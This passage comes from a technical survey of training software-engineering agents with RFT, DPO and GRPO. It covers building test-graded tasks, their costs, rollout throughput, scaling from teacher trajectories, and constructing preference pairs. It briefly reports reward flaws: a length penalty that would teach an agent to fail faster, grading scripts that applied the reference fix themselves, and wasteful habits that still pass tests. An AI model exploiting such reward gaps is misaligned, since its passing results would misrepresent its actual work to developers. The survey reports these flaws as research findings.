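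With a length penalty, attempts with the same test result can have different rewards. Suppose that all eight attempts fail, four of them quickly and four after enough turns to incur a penalty of 0.5. The rewards are 0 and −0.5, and normalisation turns them into advantages of +1 and −1, as large as in a group with four passes and four failures, so the agent would learn to fail faster. DAPO's condition counts passes and failures, so it excludes this group. Golubev and colleagues describe a slightly different rule, which drops attempts whose advantage is zero and would therefore keep the group in the batch.

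## What must exist before training starts, and what does it cost?

All three methods need attempts graded by tests. Before an agent can attempt a problem, someone has to find a suitable one, get an old version of the code running and confirm that the tests distinguish a working fix from a failed one. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, called the lack of such environments a key barrier to training coding agents.

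### From a pull request to a task

GitHub holds millions of fixed bugs, but few of them come in a form that a computer can run and grade. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the conversion and produced 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories. The DeepChem task comes from this kind of process, which has five steps:

1. The team downloaded about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues. They kept those that resolved a single issue, changed 1 to 15 files, and touched both the tests and the rest of the code. About 153,400 remained.
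2. They split each pull request in two. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the other changes became the reference fix.
3. A language model read files such as the README and wrote a recipe for installing the project and its dependencies (the other software it needs). If the installation or the tests failed, the model revised the recipe using the error log.
4. The team ran the hidden tests in a container, before and after applying the reference fix. At least one test had to be fail-to-pass, and all of them had to pass once the fix was in.
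5. They saved the result as an *image*, a template from which a computer can start fresh containers, and recorded the exact version of every dependency.

Installation is a major bottleneck. The model found a working installation recipe for at least one task in only 31% of the repositories, and about one candidate in seven became a task. The DeepChem task has no pass-to-pass tests because, in the fourth step, the team ran only the tests in files that the pull request had changed, and the DeepChem developer had added one new file with one test.

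*Flaky* tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, so running them once before and once after the fix cannot identify them. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times before training and removed tasks with inconsistent results. Most of the inconsistency came from calls to outside services and rounding errors. Fifty runs have a 92% chance of exposing a test that fails one time in 20, but only a 39% chance of exposing one that fails one time in 100, so some flaky tests probably remain.

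Golubev and colleagues also removed tasks that needed large changes, tasks whose tests required the agent to guess a name, and tasks that a language model had rated as poor. Of the 21,336 tasks, 7,249 remained. The ratings are a weak filter. Badertdinov and colleagues had trained the rating model on the human judgments behind SWE-bench Verified. On held-out tasks, its ratings of whether an issue was clear matched the human judgments 79% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have matched 80%. Its ratings of whether the tests were fair matched 67% of the time, against 56% for the more common answer.

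For the earlier SWE-Gym collection, Pan and colleagues set up the environments largely by hand. They extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 repositories but built environments for only 11 of those repositories. This took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 CPU core-hours, and yielded 2,438 tasks. Nearly a third of these tasks come from the pandas library. Each task has 761 tests on average, 10 of them fail-to-pass, compared with DeepChem's single test.

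Newer pipelines automate more of the repair work. In *daVinci-Env* (2026), a program inspects a repository, writes the build instructions and a test script, builds the image and runs the script. After any failure, it uses a short diagnosis to try again. Automation can also introduce faults. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked tasks from the resulting collection and found that about 2.5% had a grading script that applied the reference fix itself, so the reward did not depend on what the agent had done.

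### Starting from commits, or from working code

Many bug fixes have no issue attached and no new tests. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) used such fixes by starting from *commits*, the saved changes in a repository's history. They selected small commits, with at most 100 edited lines outside the tests, and searched semi-manually for dependency versions that worked together. If a commit had no suitable test, a language model that could see the fix wrote one. A model also wrote the issue from the code change and the output of the failing tests, and was told to describe the bug without revealing the solution.

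This produced 8,135 tasks. Removing repositories that also appear in SWE-bench left 4,578 tasks from 10 repositories, which the team used for training. Using artificial issues seems to have reduced performance very little. A model trained on 400 trajectories from these tasks solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% for one trained on 400 trajectories from real issues.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order of work. They first got the latest version of each repository running, then broke it in hundreds of ways. A coding agent attempted the installation, and a person checked the result, which took about seven minutes per repository. The team then created bugs by four methods:

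- A language model rewrote a function from its description, or deliberately introduced an error.
- A script made mechanical changes, such as removing a condition or swapping an operator.
- A language model undid an old pull request in the current code.
- A script combined several existing bugs into a harder task.

The team kept a bug only if it made at least one previously passing test fail. About 40% of the mechanical changes did so, as did 56% of the errors that the model introduced on purpose. Undoing the bug gives the reference fix, and the tests are already known to pass on the original code. A language model then wrote an issue for each bug.

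| Collection | Source of the tasks | Tasks | Repositories | Storage | Reported cost of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | pull requests, set up by hand | 2,438 | 11 | 6 TB | 200 hours of labor, 10,000 core hours |
| SWE-rebench | pull requests, set up automatically | 21,336 | 3,468 | – | – |
| R2E-Gym, training subset | commits | 4,578 | 10 | 4 TB | – |
| SWE-smith | bugs added to working code | 50,137 | 128 | 295 GB | 20 hours of labor, $1,360 |

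SWE-Gym took about five minutes of human work per task, and SWE-smith took less than two seconds. The $1,360 for SWE-smith includes issue texts for only 10,000 of the bugs. Writing them for the rest would cost about another $1,000 at the reported 2.5 cents each.

The difference in storage comes mainly from the number of images. SWE-Gym has one image per task, while all SWE-smith tasks from a repository share one. Yang and colleagues estimate that 50,000 tasks with an image each would need 50 to 150 terabytes.

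Models may learn less from each cheap task. SWE-smith's bugs have a median of only five edited lines, and its 128 repositories are far fewer than SWE-rebench's 3,468. The kind of bug may matter too. In a small comparison, models trained on undone pull requests solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified, those trained on mechanical changes, which cost almost nothing to make, solved 8.6%, and those trained on deliberate errors solved 5.7%.

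### Which method needs what, and when

Besides a collection of tasks, training may require executable tests, recorded trajectories, and environments that stay available throughout.

| Resource | RFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | with at least one pass | with at least one pass and one failure | that the current model solves only sometimes |
| Runnable tests | once, to select the passes | once, to label passes and failures | after every rollout |
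| Recorded trajectories | passes, from any model | passes and failures, from any model | none |
| Running environments | while collecting attempts | while collecting attempts | throughout training |

With RFT and DPO, developers can collect the attempts, run the tests once, shut down the environments and train offline. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith both released trajectories, so anyone with enough graphics processors (GPUs) can skip the collection and fine-tune on those, using containers only for evaluation. Repeating either method with fresh attempts requires the environments again. GRPO needs no recorded trajectories in principle, but developers often start with a round of RFT so that the model succeeds often enough to learn.

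Recording trajectories can cost far more than building the tasks. Pan and colleagues estimate that an attempt by a frontier model usually costs $1 or more. They stopped at 491 successful trajectories, with most of their tasks unused, mainly for lack of budget. SWE-smith reports 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, mostly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. With each attempt capped at $2, the total could have reached about $36,000, or 26 times the cost of building the whole task collection.

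A developer who has trajectories but no cluster for running containers can use RFT or DPO but not standard GRPO. One who has plenty of environments but no teacher model can use GRPO if the model being trained can already solve some of the tasks.

### What 8,000 attempts yield

Suppose a developer samples eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. The model never solves 500 of them, solves 400 three times in eight, and always solves the other 100. The same 8,000 attempts give each method a different amount to learn from:

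| Method | Tasks that contribute | Training data | Attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 500 | 2,000 passing trajectories | 2,000 |
| DPO | 400 | up to 6,000 pairs | 3,200 |
| GRPO | 400 | 3,200 rollouts with a nonzero advantage | 3,200 |

RFT's 2,000 trajectories consist of 1,200 from the partly solved tasks and 800 from the tasks the model always solves. The easiest tenth of the collection supplies 40% of the data. Yang and colleagues found that repeatedly solved tasks made their model worse, so they kept at most three trajectories per task. The same cap here would leave 1,500 trajectories, including 300 from the easiest tasks.

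The 6,000 pairs also overlap, because the 15 pairs from each partly solved task reuse the same eight trajectories. If the developer used each trajectory only once, there would be 1,200 pairs.

GRPO gets no gradient from the tests on the other 4,800 rollouts, and it needs new rollouts each time it returns to a task. Ten passes over the tasks would take 80,000 rollouts, while RFT and DPO could make ten passes over the data from the original 8,000. In Du and colleagues' system, a rollout took about 15 minutes on average, including setup and testing. At that speed, 8,000 rollouts would take 16 hours on 128 parallel environments, and 80,000 would take almost a week.

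Real collections can be less favorable than this example. Du and colleagues had a model attempt each task four times before training. In the unscreened pool, it never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%, which left 14% with mixed results. They kept 2,699 tasks that the model had solved one to three times. Screening 21,681 tasks takes about 87,000 rollouts, more than the roughly 65,000 in one of their later training runs. However, three runs shared the screened set.

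Some rollouts were still wasted after this screening. The model being trained was different from the one used for screening, and it generated eight rollouts per task. In the run with the OpenHands scaffold, 44.7% of the groups had equal rewards in the first pass over the tasks. The share had risen to 51.4% by the last pass because the agent had learned to solve more of the tasks in all eight rollouts.

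### How much of the training time goes to rollouts

During GRPO, the GPUs that update the model depend on a steady supply of finished attempts, or rollouts. In *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took 81.8% of the total running time when researchers trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench tasks, even though rollouts had four times as many GPUs as updates. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports about 95% for a text-game agent, which runs no software tests.

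Running the hidden tests adds little to the time each attempt takes. In *Dockerless* (2026), rollouts averaged 2,308 seconds, and computing the reward took another 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the method. In Du and colleagues' system, the agent's own work took 91.3% of the average attempt's time, sandbox setup took 2.3%, and testing took 3.9%.

Faster text generation would shorten only part of a rollout, because the agent also waits for its commands to run. In *RollArt* (2025), an average training iteration on SWE-bench tasks took 366 seconds, and the model was generating text for 54% of that time. This share will vary with the model, the hardware and how long the repositories' tests take.

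Attempts also differ greatly in length. In a coding-agent test in *Heddle* (2026), the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. *Synchronous* training waits for the last attempt to finish before updating the model. Golubev and colleagues accepted these delays so that every attempt in a round came from the same version of the model. They used 128 H200 GPUs, and each round in the first stage had 3,000 attempts. They requested half a processor core and 2 GB of memory for each agent, so running all 3,000 at once would require 1,500 cores and 6 TB of memory.

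*Asynchronous* training reduces the waiting by letting new attempts start while others finish, but some of the data then comes from a slightly older policy. Du and colleagues estimate that it cut the time per training step from 1.9 hours to 1.0, after correcting for a difference in GPU speed. The updates still had to wait for rollouts 40.8% of the time with one scaffold and 66.1% with another. RFT and DPO avoid this problem because developers can collect all the attempts first and reserve the training GPUs later.

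### Training without containers

*SWE-World* (2026) distinguishes a container from a simpler sandbox, in which an agent can read and edit any repository but cannot necessarily run its code. Ensuring that the code runs requires container images that are difficult to build and expensive to store and distribute. Many shared computing clusters also don't let ordinary users manage containers.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the containers with features of the Linux operating system. Each attempt gets a private directory, and its processes cannot access files outside it. The Python dependencies go into a *virtual environment*, a folder of about 100 MB that shares the main Python installation. Compressed copies of these folders replace the container images.

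Running without containers reduced storage for SWE-smith from 295 GB to 13.5 GB and cut the time to set up an environment from 89 seconds to about 24. Whole rollouts took 15% to 29% less time. The team trained three small models with reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks, once with containers and once without, and tested all of them in the standard containers. Two of the three models had also learned from trajectories collected in the same setup as their reinforcement learning.

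| Model | SWE-bench Verified, with containers | SWE-bench Verified, without containers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 5.2% → 8.6% | 5.8% → 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.8% → 12.4% | 7.0% → 11.8% |
| 7B model already trained on Claude's attempts | 13.4% → 16.4% | 13.4% → 16.8% |

The final scores differ by 0.4 to 0.6 points, or two to three tasks out of 500, and two of the three scores are higher without containers. The results show no sign of a loss from omitting containers, but the models are weak and the comparison could miss a difference of a point or two.

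The savings depend on the system. Yuan and colleagues limited each attempt to 300 seconds, so saving 65 seconds of preparation made a large difference. Du and colleagues kept their containers but built the images in advance and loaded only the parts that each task needed. Their preparation took an average of 22 seconds out of a 920-second attempt, which leaves little time to save. On a single machine with 256 simultaneous environments, rollouts took 551 seconds without containers and 431 with them, because unpacking so many environments overloaded the disk and processors. Spreading the environments over two machines made the container-free rollouts faster, at 259 seconds compared with 416.

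Yuan and colleagues also kept only about 20,000 of SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks, those that worked with the default installation commands. The method runs only on Linux and cannot handle tasks that modify the kernel. Its isolation is weaker than a container's, and they advise against using it for untrusted code.

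## How far does fine-tuning on passing attempts go?

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model on 491 passing trajectories and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. By February 2026, another model of about that size had reached 59.4% after training on 155,144 trajectories. Both teams used the simplest form of RFT, with trajectories taken from stronger models.

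### From 491 trajectories to 155,144

Pan and colleagues collected their 491 trajectories by running GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Gym tasks in the OpenHands scaffold. The trajectories averaged about 19 turns and 18,578 tokens. Some of what the student models learned was basic. On SWE-bench Verified, training cut the share of attempts in which a 7B student got stuck repeating the same action from 39.6% to 21.0%, and the share it ended without editing any code from 45.8% to 33.8%. Its score rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. The 32B model improved steadily as it was trained on a quarter, half and all of the data, so the team expected more trajectories to help.

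Yang and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 5,016 trajectories, ten times as many, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced on SWE-smith tasks. The resulting model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. To allow a comparison with SWE-Gym, they also trained the base model on only 500 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model scored 28.2%, almost eight points more than Pan and colleagues reached with about the same amount of data. The tasks, the scaffold and the mix of teachers differed, so any of these could explain the gap.

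The largest of the three datasets is Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026). The team ran Qwen3-Coder-480B four or eight times on each of 51,201 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench. This produced 258,134 trajectories, of which 155,144 passed the tests. Generating all of them cost about $130,000, or 84 cents per passing trajectory. Training on the passing trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score by 23 points, to 59.4%.

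| | Pan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Together AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories used for training | 491 | 5,016 | 155,144 |
| Teacher | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| Scaffold | OpenHands | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
| Context length (tokens) | 32,000 | 32,768 | 128,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% → 20.6% | 6.8% → 40.2% | 36.4% → 59.4% |

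### Why the three scores are not a scaling curve

Almost everything else in the table varies along with the number of trajectories, so comparing these scores doesn't isolate the effect of more data. CoderForge has 31 times as much training data as SWE-smith, yet its gain over the base model is ten points smaller. CoderForge started from a base model that was already almost as good as the finished SWE-smith model.

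Context length matters because it limits how much of an attempt the model can take in. The median CoderForge trajectory has 38,052 tokens, so more than half of them would not fit into the context that Pan and colleagues or Yang and colleagues used. The base model matters as well. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports 48.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same 5,016 SWE-smith trajectories, 8.4 points more than Yang and colleagues' model, with no new data. (That model also had a longer context.)

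A fairer test of quantity keeps the teacher, base model and scaffold fixed. In *SWE-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on either 32,161 passing trajectories or a random tenth of them. The full set gave scores 10.2, 1.8 and 9.8 points higher. The random tenth left two of the models slightly worse than before fine-tuning.

In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of dataset sizes but did not use tests to filter the data. Their teacher model wrote patches but could not run code. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 42.1% when trained on data from 4,000 pull requests and 49.1% with data from 150,000. The average gain was about 1.3 points per doubling, with the fastest gains before 32,000 pull requests.

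The closest match to CoderForge is *SWE-Lego* (2026), which reports 52.6% for the same base model, Qwen3-32B, after training on 18,000 validated trajectories. CoderForge uses eight to nine times as many trajectories and scores 6.8 points higher. More data still seems to help at this scale, but gaining a few points takes far more of it.

### What the tests throw away

Together AI discarded 102,990 trajectories, 40% of those it had generated. Some came from tasks the teacher solved on another attempt, but the tasks it never solved, which tend to be the hardest, contributed nothing to the training data.

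In *FailForge*, Lv, E and colleagues (2026) tried to recover tasks that their teacher model had failed. The teacher, Kimi-K2.6, made five attempts at each of 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks and failed all five on 832. For each of these, an agent read the failed attempts, the test output and the human fix, then wrote general advice on how to investigate such a problem. A second model rejected advice that gave away the fix. The teacher then tried again with the advice in its context, and the researchers removed the advice from any successful attempts before training the student on them.

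The advice recovered more than 26% of the 832 tasks. To check that extra sampling alone was not responsible, Lv and colleagues gave every alternative the same five additional attempts per failed task. The student in this comparison was Qwen3.5-4B:

| Data added to ordinary RFT | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 59.6% |
| Successes from more sampling | 63.0% |
| Successes with a hint about the particular bug | 63.8% |
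| Successes with general advice | 66.2% |

Sampling more on the hard tasks was enough to get about half of the gain. Hints about the particular bug recovered more tasks than general advice did but produced a weaker student, perhaps because an agent that already knows where to look skips the investigation that the student needs to learn. In a check against human labels, the filter for leaked fixes caught 78% of the leaks.

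### Keeping the failures but masking the mistakes

RFT discards the useful steps in failed trajectories along with the mistakes.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) kept failed trajectories and excluded only their harmful steps from the training loss. It used 5,000 passing and 5,000 failing trajectories from SWE-smith. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful without knowing whether the attempt had passed. The student did not learn to produce the harmful steps, but they stayed in its context, so it could still learn how the teacher recovered from them. Labelling the 5,000 failures cost $660.

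The student was again Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct in SWE-agent, which solves 7.0% of the benchmark without fine-tuning. Slinko and colleagues ran each trained model seven times:

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| 5,000 passes (ordinary RFT) | 30.9% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| Both sets, nothing masked | 28.5% |
| Both sets, harmful steps masked in failures only | 32.2% |
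| Both sets, harmful steps masked throughout | 29.4% |

Masking the failures beat ordinary RFT by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), a small gain from twice as many trajectories. Two training runs with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, so the researchers repeated the training on failures alone, three times without masking and twice with it. Masking still helped by about a point.

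The critic is unreliable. On 444 hand-labelled steps, it flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. This may explain why masking the passing trajectories as well lowered the score. Steps in a passing trajectory are more likely to be useful, so the critic can easily remove more good steps than bad ones.

In the most surprising row, the student trained on failures alone went from 7.0% to 28.5%. That is about 90% of the gain from ordinary RFT. This student mostly learned how a competent agent works in this scaffold, which the teacher's failed attempts also show.

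### Bad habits that pass the tests

The tests check only the final patch, so RFT also trains the student to copy any pointless searches, mistyped commands and needless edits in a passing attempt. More than a quarter of the trajectories from Yang and colleagues' student contained at least ten similar actions in a row, compared with under 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 89% of attempts with such runs failed. The student probably did not learn these loops from its teacher, but filtering attempts by pass or fail does little to train the student out of them.

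Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a judge model to guide the agent during each attempt. At each turn, the agent proposed three or five actions, and the judge chose one to execute. The judge followed four human-written rubrics, which rewarded keeping to a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning from earlier findings and avoiding errors. In a second version, the judge chose between segments of several turns. The training set included only trajectories that also passed the tests.

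The student, Seed-OSS-36B, trained on 500 of its own trajectories in each condition. It scored 28.0% before training and 36.6% after training on trajectories filtered by tests alone. With the rubrics, it scored 39.3% when the judge chose among three actions and 42.6% with five. The best version also needed fewer turns per task, 32.0 instead of 35.2. However, the judge could see the human fix, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the answer rather than from the rubrics. Huang and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

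Zheng and colleagues did sort finished trajectories. They scored each of the 32,161 passing attempts on five points:

- whether the agent looked at the code before editing and ran a check afterwards
- how often its tool calls succeeded
- whether it repeated a call with the same arguments
- whether it had read the fix in the repository's history
- how far its patch exceeded the size of the human fix

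Similar issues were grouped to preserve variety, and the best 10% of trajectories were kept. A language model then divided each remaining trajectory into segments, such as one that traces where the code uses a function, and scored each segment from 0 to 10. The student model learned only from segments that scored at least 7.

| Base model | Before | All passes | Random 10% | Best 10% | Best 10%, weak segments masked |
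|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 36.8% | 26.6% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4% | 41.4% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 44.8% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 53.2% |

Choosing trajectories carefully is clearly better than choosing them at random. But training on only the selected 10% beat training on all of them for just one of the three models, and the consistent improvement came from masking segments. Zheng and colleagues did not report results for masking with all 32,161 trajectories, which might have been better still. They also chose the 10% and the threshold of 7 using Qwen3-Coder's results on this same benchmark, so that model's score is somewhat inflated. The full method also beat training on all passes with all three models on SWE-bench Pro, by 2.1 to 3.7 points.

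Oddly, masking parts of passing trajectories helped in Zheng and colleagues' experiment but hurt in Slinko and colleagues'. Slinko and colleagues' critic judged single steps without the human fix, whereas Zheng and colleagues' model judged whole segments and could compare them with the fix. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) also uses the fix, to guide the teacher towards short attempts in which each step follows from evidence. Training on its 1,800 curated trajectories beat ordinary filtering by up to 10.8 points. These methods all need more information than the tests provide, but it is usually available because tasks built from pull requests come with a fix.

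### Can a model learn from its own passes?

All the large gains in the first table came from training with a teacher. Pan and colleagues also tried to improve their model without one. They ran their fine-tuned 32B model on SWE-Gym six times and collected 868 successful trajectories. When they retrained the original base model on these plus the teachers' 491, the score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

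Pan and colleagues suggested that a stronger base model or a better training algorithm might be needed. The student's own trajectories, which made up nearly two thirds of the new data, may also have diluted the teachers' better examples. In a separate experiment with Moatless, a scaffold with a fixed workflow, they limited each task to two successes to offset the bias towards easy tasks. Training on the resulting 62 trajectories gave 9.7% and training on all 172 gave 9.3%, a difference of about one task in 300. Two rounds of self-training in Moatless raised a 7B model from 7.0% to 10.0% and a 32B model from 19.0% to 19.7%.

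Self-training can work much better than this. Huang and colleagues' model gained 8.6 points from 500 of its own passing attempts, without rubrics. It had never trained on OpenHands trajectories, so it had a lot to gain from becoming more consistent at things it could already sometimes do. The team excluded tasks that the model solved in all five trial attempts.

They then repeated the experiment with a stronger starting model. Adding 500 trajectories from Claude Opus 4 to the model's earlier fine-tuning data had brought its score to 48.0%. After training on its own passing attempts, it scored 46.8%, a drop of six tasks that the researchers regard as normal fluctuation. With the rubrics, it reached 50.6%.

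The same pretrained model reached 36.6% with 500 of its own trajectories and 48.0% with 500 from Claude Opus 4. This comparison is not controlled, because the data entered training at different stages and the model's own attempts were limited to 20 turns. *CyberForge* (2026) compares the two sources of data more directly, on repairing security vulnerabilities. Student models of every size improved when they trained on their own trajectories. On PatchEval, one of the two benchmarks, students that trained on GPT-5.4-mini's trajectories scored 2.4 to 6.7 points higher than those that trained on their own.

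Training a model on its own passing attempts mainly makes its existing successes more frequent. This may be why it helped the weaker model that Huang and colleagues tested but not the stronger one.

### Does the teacher set the ceiling?

Training a model to reproduce a stronger model's output is called *distillation*. RFT on a teacher's trajectories is a form of distillation in which the tests only select which outputs to copy. Slinko and colleagues' result with failed trajectories suggests that most of the improvement comes from copying the teacher, at least for a weak student.

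Ludwig and colleagues think their teacher partly limits how good their student can become, but this is less clear. They trained the student first on 300,000 trajectories in which the teacher could not run code, then on 13,000 in which it could. They did not filter either set by test results. They also evaluated the teacher, the same model Together AI used.

| Student | Teacher | Student's score | Teacher's score |
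|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, 32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| *Kimi-Dev*, 72B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6% | 62.3% |
| CoderForge, 4B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 43.0% | 69.6% |
| CoderForge, 32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 59.4% | 69.6% |
| Ludwig and colleagues, 32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 62.2% | 69.6% |
| Ludwig and colleagues, 32B, unable to run code | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.7% | 59.4% |

No student in the table matches its teacher, and most score so far below it that something other than the teacher's ability must be limiting them. The two CoderForge students learned from the same teacher and dataset, but the larger one scored 16.4 points higher, so the 4B model's size clearly limits its score more than the teacher does. The student that comes closest to its teacher does so in the setting without code execution, where it had by far the most training examples.

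A student can also, in principle, outperform its teacher. If a teacher solves a task once in four attempts, RFT trains the student only on the successful attempt. A student that learned this perfectly would be more reliable than the teacher, at least on similar tasks. In *CyberForge*, a 31-billion-parameter student solved ten problems that neither its teacher nor its own base model had solved. Some of these successes may be luck, since an agent's results vary from run to run, but they are evidence against a strict ceiling at the teacher's level.

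Training a strong student to copy another model may help it little, and may even make it worse. In *SWE-OPD*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on trajectories from the larger Qwen3.6-27B, including the failed ones, and the student's score fell from 57.9% to 54.8%. Slinko and colleagues' student, which started at 7.0%, gained more than 21 points from a similarly unfiltered mixture. He, Chen and colleagues expect that keeping only the passing trajectories would recover part of the loss, but they did not test this.

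The student did better when it made the attempts itself and the teacher scored every token it wrote. This raised its score to between 60.5% and 61.7%, depending on the loss. The method, *on-policy distillation*, still needs a teacher, but the student learns about situations its own actions lead to. It also uses the failed attempts, since the training signal comes from the teacher's probabilities, not the tests.

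## How are preference pairs built from an agent's attempts?

DPO trains on preference pairs, so it can use the failed attempts that ordinary RFT discards. Hidden tests grade whole attempts, so the simplest pair is a complete passing trajectory and a complete failing one on the same task. Developers can also pair two individual decisions made at the same point in an attempt. These pairs are more precise, but their labels must come from another source because the tests don't grade individual decisions.

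### Whole trajectories or single decisions?

Suppose two attempts at the DeepChem issue both reproduce the bug and open the right file. One updates the stored size in `set_shard()` and passes. The other edits a different function, spends thirty turns trying to work out why the size is still wrong, and fails. Pairing the two trajectories requires only the test results, but it brings back the credit assignment problem. DPO makes the sensible first steps of the failing attempt less likely. It also reinforces poor decisions in the passing one, as Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*. The first steps would cancel out if they were identical, but two attempts rarely word their reasoning the same way.

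The thirty extra turns also make the failing trajectory much longer, so even more of the gap can come from tokens unrelated to the edit. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, which trained phone agents to respect a user's attitude to privacy. Their paired trajectories differed in length, and only a few steps involved privacy. Standard DPO scored 31.9 on their measure of compliance. Giving the privacy-related steps more weight raised this to 38.9, and ignoring the filler steps added to even out the lengths raised it to 46.2. Their weights came from hand-written rules about privacy, and similar rules for debugging would be much harder to write.

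A single-decision pair avoids most of this. Both actions follow the same history, and only their tokens enter the DPO loss. In the DeepChem example, the pair would contain only the two edits. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, treats this as the most important choice in building pairs for a web agent. It recommends finding two attempts that reached the same page and then diverged, for instance when one set a priority field to "High" and the other set it to "Low".

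### SEAlign: finding forks in finished attempts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAlign*, built single-decision pairs for a coding agent without running any attempt twice:

1. They collected attempts at SWE-Gym tasks from agents running on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in OpenHands. After filtering, they had 3,168 trajectories for 186 tasks, or about 17 per task. Of these, 677 passed and 2,491 failed. The average length was just under 20,000 tokens.
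2. They merged the attempts at each task into a tree. Attempts that begin with the same actions share a branch until they first differ. Attempts that kept repeating an action, or that overlapped with no others, were the ones they filtered out.
3. They scored each action in the tree by the share of attempts passing through it that succeeded.
4. Where two actions followed the same history and their scores differed by more than 0.5, they kept the two as a *critical pair*. This gave 983 pairs.
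5. They fine-tuned the student on the passing trajectories, then applied DPO to the critical pairs.

For example, suppose ten attempts share a history. Six of them then edit `set_shard()`, and five of those pass, for a score of 0.83. The other four edit another function, and one passes, for a score of 0.25. The difference is 0.58, so the two edits form a critical pair.

Zhang and colleagues call this Monte Carlo tree search, which normally explores new branches to estimate their value. Here the scores come only from existing attempts, and with 17 per task, soon only a few share each branch. If only two attempts reach a fork, and one passes while the other fails, their next actions score 1 and 0. The pair then counts as critical even if the decisive mistake came thirty turns later.

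The student models were Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models. On SWE-bench Verified, the 7B model rose from 0.8% to 18.6% and the 14B model from 2.8% to 21.8%. SWE-Gym's 7B and 14B models, which were trained only on passing trajectories, scored 10.6% and 16.4%, but their training data also came from a different set.

Much of the improvement came from learning to use the scaffold. On HumanEvalFix, a set of short debugging exercises, training raised the 14B model's score from 31.1% to 62.8% in the OpenHands scaffold but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.4% without a scaffold. The gain carried over poorly to another scaffold, AutoCodeRover, where the share of SWE-bench Lite tasks the model solved rose from 2.0% to 5.7% after training.

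Zhang and colleagues also trained the 14B model with parts of the method removed:

| Training | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| DPO on whole-trajectory pairs | 5.3% |
| DPO on critical pairs, no fine-tuning first | 10.7% |
| Fine-tuning on passes only | 13.0% |
| Fine-tuning on passes, then DPO on critical pairs | 17.7% |

Training on the critical pairs added 4.7 points to the fine-tuned model's score, or 14 of the 300 tasks. The model trained on whole-trajectory pairs did badly, but Zhang and colleagues don't state whether it was fine-tuned first. If it was, DPO on whole trajectories undid most of the gain from fine-tuning. If it wasn't, its score should be compared with 10.7%, and the model trained on critical pairs still solved twice as many tasks.

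Building the pairs still required a test result for every attempt. Testing each one took nearly five minutes on a 16-processor server, so testing all 3,168 one at a time would take about 11 days.

### Running both sides of a fork

Developers can get more reliable labels by returning the agent to a saved point, trying different actions and seeing how each turns out. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Davinci-Tool* with a 30-billion-parameter model that calls functions to use software services, such as a shop's order system. They first fine-tuned it on 30,395 verified trajectories. The model then worked through a task once, always choosing its most likely output, while the system saved the environment's state before up to ten decisions.

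At each saved point, the model sampled two alternatives to its original decision. The system restored the state, carried out each alternative and let the model continue to the end, again using its most likely output. A program then checked whether the task was complete. If one decision led to success and another to failure, the two became a pair. This takes at most 21 runs per task: the original and two for each of the ten saved points.

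The procedure produced 1,150 pairs. The shared history averaged 3,340 tokens, while each decision averaged only about 70. DPO on these pairs raised the model's scores on three tool-use benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
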